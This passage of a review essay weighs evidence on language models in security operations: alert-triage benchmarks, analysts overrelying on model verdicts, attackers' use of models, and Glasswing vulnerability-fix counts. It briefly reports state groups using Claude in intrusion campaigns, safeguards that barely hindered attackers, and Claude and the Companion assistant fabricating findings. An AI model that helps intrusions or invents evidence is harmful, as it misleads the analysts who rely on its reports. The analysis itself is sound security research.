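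Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several instances of the model. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has found evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. With the same GPT-4.1, it missed only 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and had an F1 of 0.958. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts and cost about 11 cents per alert, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day.

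The improvement is impressive, but the alerts were unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a program that passed on every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have an F1 of 0.989, better than AIDA's. Nobody would know in advance which rules to pick, and on another network harmless errors could trigger the same rules and make the program useless. But AIDA may have had an advantage too, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording, with different attacks, AIDA found 19 of 20 attack alerts and had an F1 of 0.927.

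The debate between roles may also matter less than it seems. On a sample of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering role alone processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system and had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952. The difference in F1 could be due to chance, so much of the gain may come from clearer instructions and tidier search results, including a reminder that an empty search doesn't prove an alert is harmless.

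*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar danger in a simulation of a large technology company. Other software had combined weak signals into alerts, and a model had to decide which alerts analysts should see. Two versions of Google's Gemini closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed many of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack.

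| | No model | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attack alerts closed, of 59 | – | 31 | 21 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert, of 39 | – | 17 | 12 |

An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one alert doesn't always hide the attack. Even so, Gemini 4 left analysts with no sign of 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected.

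Canale's final system is safer mainly because it gives the model fewer chances to dismiss an attack. Alerts with a high risk score go directly to analysts, as do certain rare and severe signals. The model can close other alerts only if its stated confidence that they are harmless is at least 90%. In three simulations, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of the 127 depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23.

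### Four models and one procedure

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a University of Oslo study, is often cited as evidence that the system matters more than the model. Four small or older models received an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of the network alerts from around that time. The attacker had scanned a web server and tried many passwords. The models had to answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

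The researchers then gave the same models a fixed procedure. The model chooses database searches from a short list and picks keywords to look for in the text logs. Ordinary software runs the searches. The model then summarises the results and, in a separate step, gives a verdict or asks for one more round of searches. The table shows how often each model was right in 100 runs.

| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, with procedure | Harmless, summary only | Harmless, with procedure |
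|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |

When models analyzed the attack, the procedure mattered far more than the choice of model. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* concludes that the structure around the model almost entirely determines whether its answers are useless or accurate.

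The results don't isolate the effect of structure, because the procedure also gave the models new evidence, including 286 failed logins for one user. With only a summary, GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain" and Claude 3 Haiku did so 99% of the time, which was sensible. Gemma failed by answering "benign" in every run. Measuring the effect of structure alone would have required letting the models search the same logs freely.

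The prompts also described the kind of behaviour to look for, including repeated login failures. A hundred runs on one attack show how consistent a model is on that attack, but are little evidence of its accuracy on others.

With the procedure, accuracy on harmless activity ranged from 0% for GPT-5-mini to 89% for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time, but it called every harmless case uncertain, so it would save analysts no work on false alarms. Gemma was less accurate on harmless activity with the procedure than without it.

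### The model or the system around it?

The strongest evidence that poor results come from the system built around the model is in ALERT-BENCH, where a new way of organising the work cut the share of attack alerts GPT-4.1 missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. The model could triage much better than it did with the first five methods. A poor result with a simple prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

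But AIDA doesn't work well with every model. When Tsegai and colleagues ran it with five open-weight models on the same 300 alerts, the F1 ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to 0.952 for Qwen3.5, with 9 billion. GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, reached only 0.717, so size is a poor guide to which model will work.

LEGION reports similar results. Agents that worked in a strict cycle of reasoning and searching had an indicator precision of 44% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 72% with GPT-5.6 Terra. When GPT-5.5 lost all its specialised search tools and had only basic database queries and a threat intelligence lookup, the share of attack events it found fell from 91% to 84%, and its precision hardly changed.

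A model's error rate on raw logs means little without knowing which searches the model can run, what it must establish before closing an alert, and which alerts it may close. A security team that replaces the model in a working product should retest the product, even if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks. The test should use the team's own logs and include known attacks, because counting the false alarms the system closed doesn't show whether it also closed alerts for real attacks.

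## Do analysts rely on models too much?

In many security teams, a model triages the alerts or drafts the report, and an analyst checks the result. This check protects the team only if the analyst notices the model's mistakes. In a randomised trial at Microsoft, analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Analysts who judged attacks from the same set without the agent missed 17%.

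The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. An analyst with this bias may act on wrong advice, for example by blocking a business partner's website because a model labeled it malicious, or may miss a problem because the model didn't flag it. Researchers found both errors in fields such as aviation long before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that people can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a useful tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

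Overreliance is hard to see in everyday work because, when a model is right, an analyst who checks its answer and one who accepts it blindly will file the same report. Their reports differ only when the model is wrong, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which some of the model's answers are wrong.

### What analysts say about checking

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations and have used language models. The participants rated five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

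The participants worried more about analysts believing a model that labels an attack harmless than about false alarms. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

A few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output. The real number may be higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One SOC manager said that when a model works well, people might skip one review because it's easier, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to that.

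The participants blamed fatigue, lack of expertise, time pressure and the coherent explanations a model can give for wrong answers. Research from other fields only partly supports them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous.

These ratings show what practitioners fear, which may differ from what goes wrong most often. The researchers also chose the five risks and defined overreliance as "excessive dependence", which already implies that it is bad.

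Practitioners sound cautious online as well. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations. The posters mostly described models as an aid to their own decisions and rarely let them act alone. They tended to use general chatbots for work that is easy to check, such as scripts and reports. But the researchers couldn't verify who the posters were, and people who tell others to check everything may still skip checks when they are busy.

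### What analysts do with a model's drafts

Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one SOC sent to GPT-4 over ten months. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. They say the analysts mainly wanted help understanding commands, scripts and logs, and didn't treat the model as a decision-maker. According to Thurner and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about what a command does.

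Even when analysts make the final decision, they can base it on false information from the model, for example if GPT-4 explains a malicious command as routine maintenance. A log of queries can't show how often this happened.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's drafts with what analysts did next. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC for 14 months and built an AI assistant called the Companion. It runs on a small open-weight model, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, each covering one alert.

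The analysts used the Companion's text in 98 of the final reports, and in 35 of these they copied it unchanged. They sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. This could mean that they trusted the drafts too much, or that most of the drafts were good.

The analysts did overrule the Companion in seven cases, closing alerts as benign that it had labelled malicious. Only one of these was a clear error by the Companion. The alert included a link to known malware as background, and the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the computer in question. The other six were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked suspicious traffic from a well-known cloud provider. The Companion's assessment focused on the suspicious pattern, while the analyst gave more weight to the block.

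The analysts also had information that the Companion lacked. The Companion's verdict was uncertain for 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet, which would look odd in many offices but is normal for students running their own devices.

Most of the analysts' corrections made the reports less alarming. They removed the recommended action from 34 reports and never added a stronger one, although they changed the verdict to a more serious one on two tickets. Judging by the published counts, they accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study would not have revealed an attack that both the Companion and the analyst missed.

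In one case, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked just like the real ones and could easily have been missed. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant, but one success can't show how many such errors they would catch. Analysts do find many errors when their task is to correct the text. In Google's study, they fixed facts in 59% of the drafts.

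The analysts used the Companion on about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks and on 48% in the last four. When it went offline for maintenance, three of them asked when it would be back. One said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts can depend on a tool this way without overrelying on it if they still check every answer, but the quality of their checking matters more as they use the tool more.

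### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

The strongest evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent. The agent sorts suspicious emails that employees report, and Microsoft says it uses a language model to judge each email's intent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group got their emails in random order and didn't know about the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it flagged as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group but weren't told about the agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate.

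The emails came from a sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to test what analysts do when it is wrong. To create a false "safe" verdict, he took a real phishing email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack with a false "safe" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The group that saw the verdicts also learned, correctly, that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "safe" verdicts were right.

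| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, seeing the verdict | Analysts wrong, without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Safe (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Safe (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

The "malicious" verdicts had little effect, and the small differences in those two rows could be due to chance. The analysts seem to have investigated these emails themselves, and those who saw the verdicts spent about 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. The "safe" verdicts had a large effect. They prevented many false alarms when they were right, but about 26 of 56 analysts missed the attack when the verdict was wrong, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group.

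Part of this difference may be due to the order of the emails. For the analysts who saw the verdicts, the missed attack always came after the emails marked malicious, among 19 harmless ones, when they may have been tired or no longer expected an attack. In the control group, it could appear anywhere. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the analysts with verdicts, but without the verdicts. Its results could therefore separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed these attacks.

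The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The agent had originally recognised all of these attacks, and the control group caught 83% of them. A real agent is more likely to miss a well-disguised attack, which more people would miss too.

Trusting the "safe" verdicts was not necessarily a bad strategy. Each analyst judged 20 emails that the agent had called safe, 19 correctly. Using the error rates in the table:

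False alarms avoided per analyst = 19 × (0.35 − 0.14) ≈ 4.0

Extra attacks missed per analyst = 1 × (0.46 − 0.17) ≈ 0.29

With the verdicts, the analysts thus raised about 14 fewer false alarms for each extra attack they missed. The trial's payment scheme gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, so by that measure they did better with the verdicts. A company that would rather investigate 50 harmless emails than miss one attack would conclude that they did worse.

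### How large were the gains?

Bono's main result is that the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure assumes that the agent closes every email it labels safe, as the product does, and that analysts read only the rest. About 83% of the gain comes from this arrangement and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, because it made none on the 93 emails. But the sample had only 11 attacks, so a perfect score is compatible with a true recall as low as about 72%. Bono writes that Microsoft measured both precision and recall at close to 80% on large samples. The gains are still large with those values. Analysts find 5.0 times as many attacks per minute if 12% of the emails are malicious, and 3.1 times as many if 20% are.

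The claim that they don't harm security is weaker. When the agent had 80% precision and recall, analysts working with it caught 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the loss at 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few points, and Bono had given a change of 3 points in either direction as an example of what would be acceptable.

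Bono also argues that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent calls safe, since they will usually agree with it. A company may reasonably decide that reading all these emails takes too much time, but the analysts who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks. If the agent closes the emails automatically, no analyst will review them.

### Smaller experiments

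In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues tested people who weren't professional analysts. In 34 sessions, participants judged phishing emails with help from a small Llama 2 model. In another 24, people with a computer science background looked for intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4. A few people took part in both.

The participants did better with a model than without one. Their F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.84 for phishing and from 0.65 to 0.77 for intrusions. Both scores with a model were higher than the models' own scores of 0.75 and 0.67. In the intrusion task, however, everyone worked without a model first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

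| What participants did | Phishing | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with the model's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite the model's right one | 8 | 6 |
| Replaced a right answer with the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |

Participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but they got far more good advice than bad. In the intrusion task, the published percentages imply that GPT-4 gave only about 6 wrong answers in 48 conversations. If participants gave up a right answer in 5 cases, GPT-4 misled nearly everyone it could have misled. Participants who started with a wrong answer accepted the right advice in 14 of 20 cases. These numbers are very small, but there is no sign that participants could tell good advice from bad.

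Confident wording made the participants more likely to follow the model. In the phishing task, a definite answer such as "This is a phishing email" multiplied the odds that they would follow the advice by about 4.8. This is risky because models' stated confidence on threat reports is often much too high.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students working alone with 10 who could use any language model. Those who could use a model did better on most of the easier tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly identified one email as harmless, compared with 18% of those working alone. But on one hard question, several students with a model chose the wrong defence.

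The researchers warn of automation bias, especially among people who recover less easily from stress, but their experiment can't establish this. They planted no wrong advice, so students who gave a wrong answer while using a model may have got it from the model or thought of it themselves. Scores on a resilience questionnaire correlated with performance at 0.86 in the group that used models and 0.49 in the other, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

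The answers to the open questions were a better reason for concern. Students with a model wrote broader and more structured answers, and most included standard advice such as staff training and password managers. But only students without a model suggested fingerprint login or a particular place in the network for the email server. If everyone on a team asks the same model, they may all overlook the same options.

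### Do analysts lose their skills?

One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" and predicted a generation of analysts who couldn't work without a model. The worry is plausible, because junior analysts learn to recognise attacks by examining thousands of harmless alerts, and companies want to hand that work to models. Some participants also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which would mean that the less experienced analysts, who find models most helpful, are the least able to check them.

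There is almost no direct evidence that security analysts lose skills by relying on models. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt that they understood a lot but learned the least. Tariq and colleagues found, more hopefully, that participants who judged three emails with the model and then three without it kept improving. But the session lasted only about half an hour, and the participants may simply have improved with practice. The study did not test how using a model for two years affects someone's ability to work alone.

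A company could find out by comparing analysts who have used a model for months with similar colleagues who haven't, on cases where neither group gets help. When a tool like the Companion goes offline for maintenance, managers can also check, with little extra effort, whether the analysts who normally use it are slower or less accurate than they were before they had it. A short slowdown would be natural after any change of tools, but a lasting drop in accuracy would suggest that their skills had faded.

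### How the catch rate sets the final error rate

The number of attacks that get through depends on the model's errors, the share of its verdicts that people review and the share of errors that the reviewers catch:

Attacks missed = attacks wrongly called safe × (1 − share reviewed × catch rate)

The table below uses invented totals to illustrate a case in which an agent calls 2,000 emails safe and 100 of them are attacks, the same 5% as in Microsoft's trial. The other rates come from Bono. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict had a catch rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, while those who didn't see it had rates of 83% and 35%. The last row also assumes that half of the agent's errors fall in the 10% of emails it is least certain about.

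| Review | Emails read | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All emails, verdict shown | 2,000 | 46 | 266 |
| All emails, verdict hidden | 2,000 | 17 | 665 |
| Random 10%, verdict hidden | 200 | 92 | 67 |
| Least certain 10%, verdict hidden | 200 | 59 | 53 |

Better checking can help more than a better model. If a new agent made half as many errors but the analysts still caught only 54% of them, 23 attacks would get through. If the analysts caught 83% of the old agent's errors, only 17 would.

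A second reviewer would probably tend to miss the same attacks as the first, because both would read the same plausible explanation. Two analysts who each caught 54% of the errors would therefore probably catch less than the 79% (1 − 0.46²) expected if they worked independently.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Having analysts decide before they see the model's answer has the best support from research outside security. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which this reduced overreliance, but none of the security experiments tested it directly. When an agent sorts emails, the dangerous errors are among those it calls safe, and judging every one of them first would take up most of the time that the agent saves. Hiding the agent's verdict only on the emails it calls malicious would lose little speed, since verdicts and explanations account for only about a fifth of the gain, but it would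 add little because analysts already check those emails themselves. The method therefore suits a few important decisions, such as an attribution that the team plans to publish, better than a long queue.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, a model's explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. In Microsoft's trial, the false "safe" verdicts came with fluent explanations, and nearly half of the analysts believed the verdicts.

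*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining a model's advice. The 24 participants, half security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Right answers | Seconds per alert | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the model is | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
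| A short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the advice | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with the reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The participants read the short written reasons fastest, but beginners sometimes accepted them uncritically. The last two kinds of explanation led to more right answers, and the difference between them could be due to chance. An explanation of what would have changed the advice might say that the alert would have been less urgent if the address weren't on a list of known threats. The analyst can then check whether the address belongs on the list.

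This experiment doesn't show that explanations reduce overreliance. Every participant got some kind of explanation, so there is no comparison with unexplained advice. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report separate results for cases where the advice was wrong. Hahn and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from real work, where analysts made little use of a tool that explained its decisions and were no more accurate with it.

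Visible sources are more promising because they make checking quick. Early versions of the Companion described their findings in words, and analysts tried them on only three tickets in about four weeks. Then the researchers added screenshots of the pages the Companion had looked up. The analysts used it on 105 more tickets by the end of July and included at least one of its screenshots in 90% of the reports. Ordinary software takes the screenshots, so the language model can't invent them.

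A genuine source can still support a wrong conclusion. In the Companion's one clear error, the malware it had looked up was real. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic, but it would not have shown whether the malware was on the computer. Banstola and colleagues measured how much of the drafts analysts used, not how many errors the analysts caught, so the screenshots clearly increased trust but may not have improved checking.

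Many of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would prefer a model that errs towards false alarms and leaves the final check to people. Microsoft's trial gives some support for this, since wrong "malicious" verdicts did little to mislead the analysts while wrong "safe" verdicts misled many. But analysts have limited time, and a model that flags nearly everything saves them no work.

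Checking a sample takes little work, but none of these studies tested it. The illustration shows that checking a random 10% of cases stops few attacks. Checking the cases the model is least certain about works better if the model is wrong more often when it is less certain. Even then, analysts should also check some cases at random, because otherwise nobody will look at the model's confident errors.

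A random sample is more useful for measuring errors. In the illustration, 200 randomly chosen "safe" emails would contain about 10 attacks, and the reviewers would find about 8. The team would learn that the agent is missing attacks, but would slightly underestimate how many. To correct the estimate, the team needs to know what share of attacks its reviewers catch. It can measure this as Bono did, by adding a few known attacks falsely marked "safe" to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find.

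## How far do the same abilities help attackers?

Attackers use language models too, often the same ones that analysts use. A summary of a software flaw can help a defender decide what to patch or an attacker decide what to exploit. Defenders learn what to look for from an incident report, but other criminals also learn what worked. Connecting scattered facts helps an analyst see that two break-ins belong to one campaign, and it might help a spy find out who supplies the parts for a drone.

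Attackers and defenders sometimes use the same model in the same case. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The company's investigators then used Claude to work through a huge amount of data about the operation.

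### What attackers do with models

Most of the evidence comes from companies that investigate attackers, because attackers don't publish their error rates. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco's threat research team, Talos, collected from attackers' own machines. The attackers mainly used models to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns on a larger scale and look for vulnerabilities. Some of those looking for vulnerabilities wanted bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws, so not all the logs come from criminals.

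Skill still made a big difference. Novices produced working programs that did little and that they couldn't improve, while experts got sophisticated results. The models' safeguards barely hindered either group, and in one case a model objected only after the attacker's tool already existed. Prompt logs are unusually direct evidence because they record what attackers asked for. But they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so the most careful attackers are probably missing.

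Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, thinks that AI often makes attacks worse. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports on a talk that Larson gave in November. Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't run, or that does something quite different from what the comments in its code describe. A group called TA4903, which used to impersonate US government agencies with sophisticated emails, now sends AI-written ones that don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense", but accepted that it helps them exploit known weaknesses faster.

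These examples probably overstate how often attackers' models fail. People recognise AI-written malware partly by its mistakes, and a good phishing email written by a model looks like any other good phishing email.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and one heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one case, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard (also known as APT29) used AI at every stage of operations against more than 20 organisations, including to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The company warns that automation on this scale could let attackers adapt faster than defenders can write new detection rules. In another case, criminals went from one stolen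 login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, and acknowledges that they aren't typical. It also tries to judge how much more harm each attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. That is very hard to know from a single case, because nobody saw the same people attempt the same attack without AI.

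A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for their ability to make many automated steps work together (orchestration), and no longer for their technical skill.

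The disagreement about skill is smaller than it seems. A novice with a model can do more than before and still do it badly, as Biasini's logs show. Orchestration also takes skill, though a different kind from writing malware by hand. Larson described failures, while Anthropic selected successes and near-successes, so we can't tell from either account what share of AI-assisted attacks work.

If Anthropic is right, though, attribution becomes harder. Analysts have often taken a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. Attackers could already plant false clues, and now a lone criminal's attack may look like a government's even without them.

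Google also sees a shift towards attacks that AI agents largely carry out. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, says in its full title that such activity "crosses a significant threshold". Google has a commercial interest in that message, since it promotes its own AI defence product in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published on the same day.

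OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian propaganda operation that spread political messages through false-front journalists and a think tank. A threat analyst, or a model searching the web, could mistake such material for an independent source.

### Errors that hinder attackers

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the Chinese campaign of 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. But Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

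The company gives no count of these errors, and the checking may not have taken long. In one of its examples, people spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving one to four hours of Claude's work. In the other, they spent 5 to 20 minutes on two to six hours of work. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks, reviewing took about 3% to 6% as long as the work itself. Some checking may have happened outside these reviews.

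There is also no evidence that Claude's errors saved the other targets. Good defences could have stopped the attackers, or the attackers could have lost interest. Some experts also doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher quoted in a news article on the AI Incident Database, said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

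Hallucination may have become less of an obstacle since then. In one theft described in the September 2026 report, criminals took login tokens for more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all the work. The report doesn't establish how many of the agents' steps failed.

Errors can also make attacks easier to detect. In August 2026, Proofpoint saw attackers exploit a chain of three browser vulnerabilities called BlueMoon. They had used language models to write the exploit from patch release notes, which defenders also use to learn what to update. According to Coker, the exploit often malfunctioned and generated so much noise that defenders could easily identify the attempts.

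### Who finds out about a mistake?

The same error rate can do much more damage to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker who gets a wrong password from a model finds out as soon as the login fails and can ask for another, but an analyst may never discover that a model has named the wrong threat actor.

Suppose each of a model's suggestions has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten works is

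1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

so a model that is usually wrong can still be very useful to someone who can test its answers. An analyst who has to publish one attribution gets one attempt, and a model that is right 20% of the time is useless for that.

However, retrying raises the risk of detection. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that someone investigates, ten attempts have a 40% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A criminal who tries thousands of companies can accept this risk, but a spy who wants to stay unnoticed inside one ministry for a year probably can't. The attempts also may not be independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake.

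How much a model helps depends more on the task than on whether the user is attacking or defending. Defenders can also test some answers quickly, for example by replaying a known attack to see whether a new detection rule catches it. Attackers, like analysts, sometimes can't easily check an answer. If a spy asks a model to pick out the important documents from hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files, the spy won't know which important ones the model missed.

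Defenders have more tasks that require a complete answer, such as repairing software. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write patches for six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without breaking anything else, and an attacker needs only one way that still works. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a defender who tested them could still have believed the flaw was fixed. The models would probably do better on simpler flaws.

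### The defender's advantages

Defenders have logs that attackers can't normally see and records of earlier incidents, and they know which odd-looking activity is normal for their organisation. A software company can also search its own source code for flaws before anyone else sees the product. A model with this information should be more useful than one working from outside.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a comment that defenders "(in theory) have the data advantage". In practice they often fail to use it, as in the GeoServer case, where an alert went unseen. Models that search logs without a lead also still miss most of the malicious events.

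Some defenders also have access to stronger models. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use Claude Mythos, a model not offered to everyone, to find flaws in important software. In a May update, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. At a partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account.

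The company selected these success stories, but the restrictions also seem to have kept the strongest models away from attackers. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. All the intrusions in the report involved weaker models. However, a company can report only the misuse it detects, and there was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

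### What the Glasswing ledger counts

Restricted access gives defenders a head start only if they use it to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and VulnCheck has been checking it. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers.

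On its own dashboard, which has the same date, Anthropic (2026) gives a much higher number of fixes.

| Glasswing's open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 |

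The 217 are 0.6% of all the possible flaws, but most of those possible flaws have had no human review, and some will turn out to be harmless. Comparing fixes with reported flaws is therefore fairer. Maintainers are known to have fixed 4% of the reported flaws according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard.

The two counts also show different trends. Garrity emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the two months from early September. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's earlier count of patched flaws as 421, so by that count maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the same period. The difference may be because the ledger doesn't mark a flaw as fixed until Anthropic publishes its details.

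Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found that some of it is correct and some rests on a misreading. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix, which could be a large part of the project.

Human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company now offers maintainers a free scanner, which moves the work of assessing the findings to people who are often volunteers.

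Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. Of the 25 reports with a decision, 24% were real, compared with the 94.2% Anthropic reports for all findings that outside firms have reviewed.

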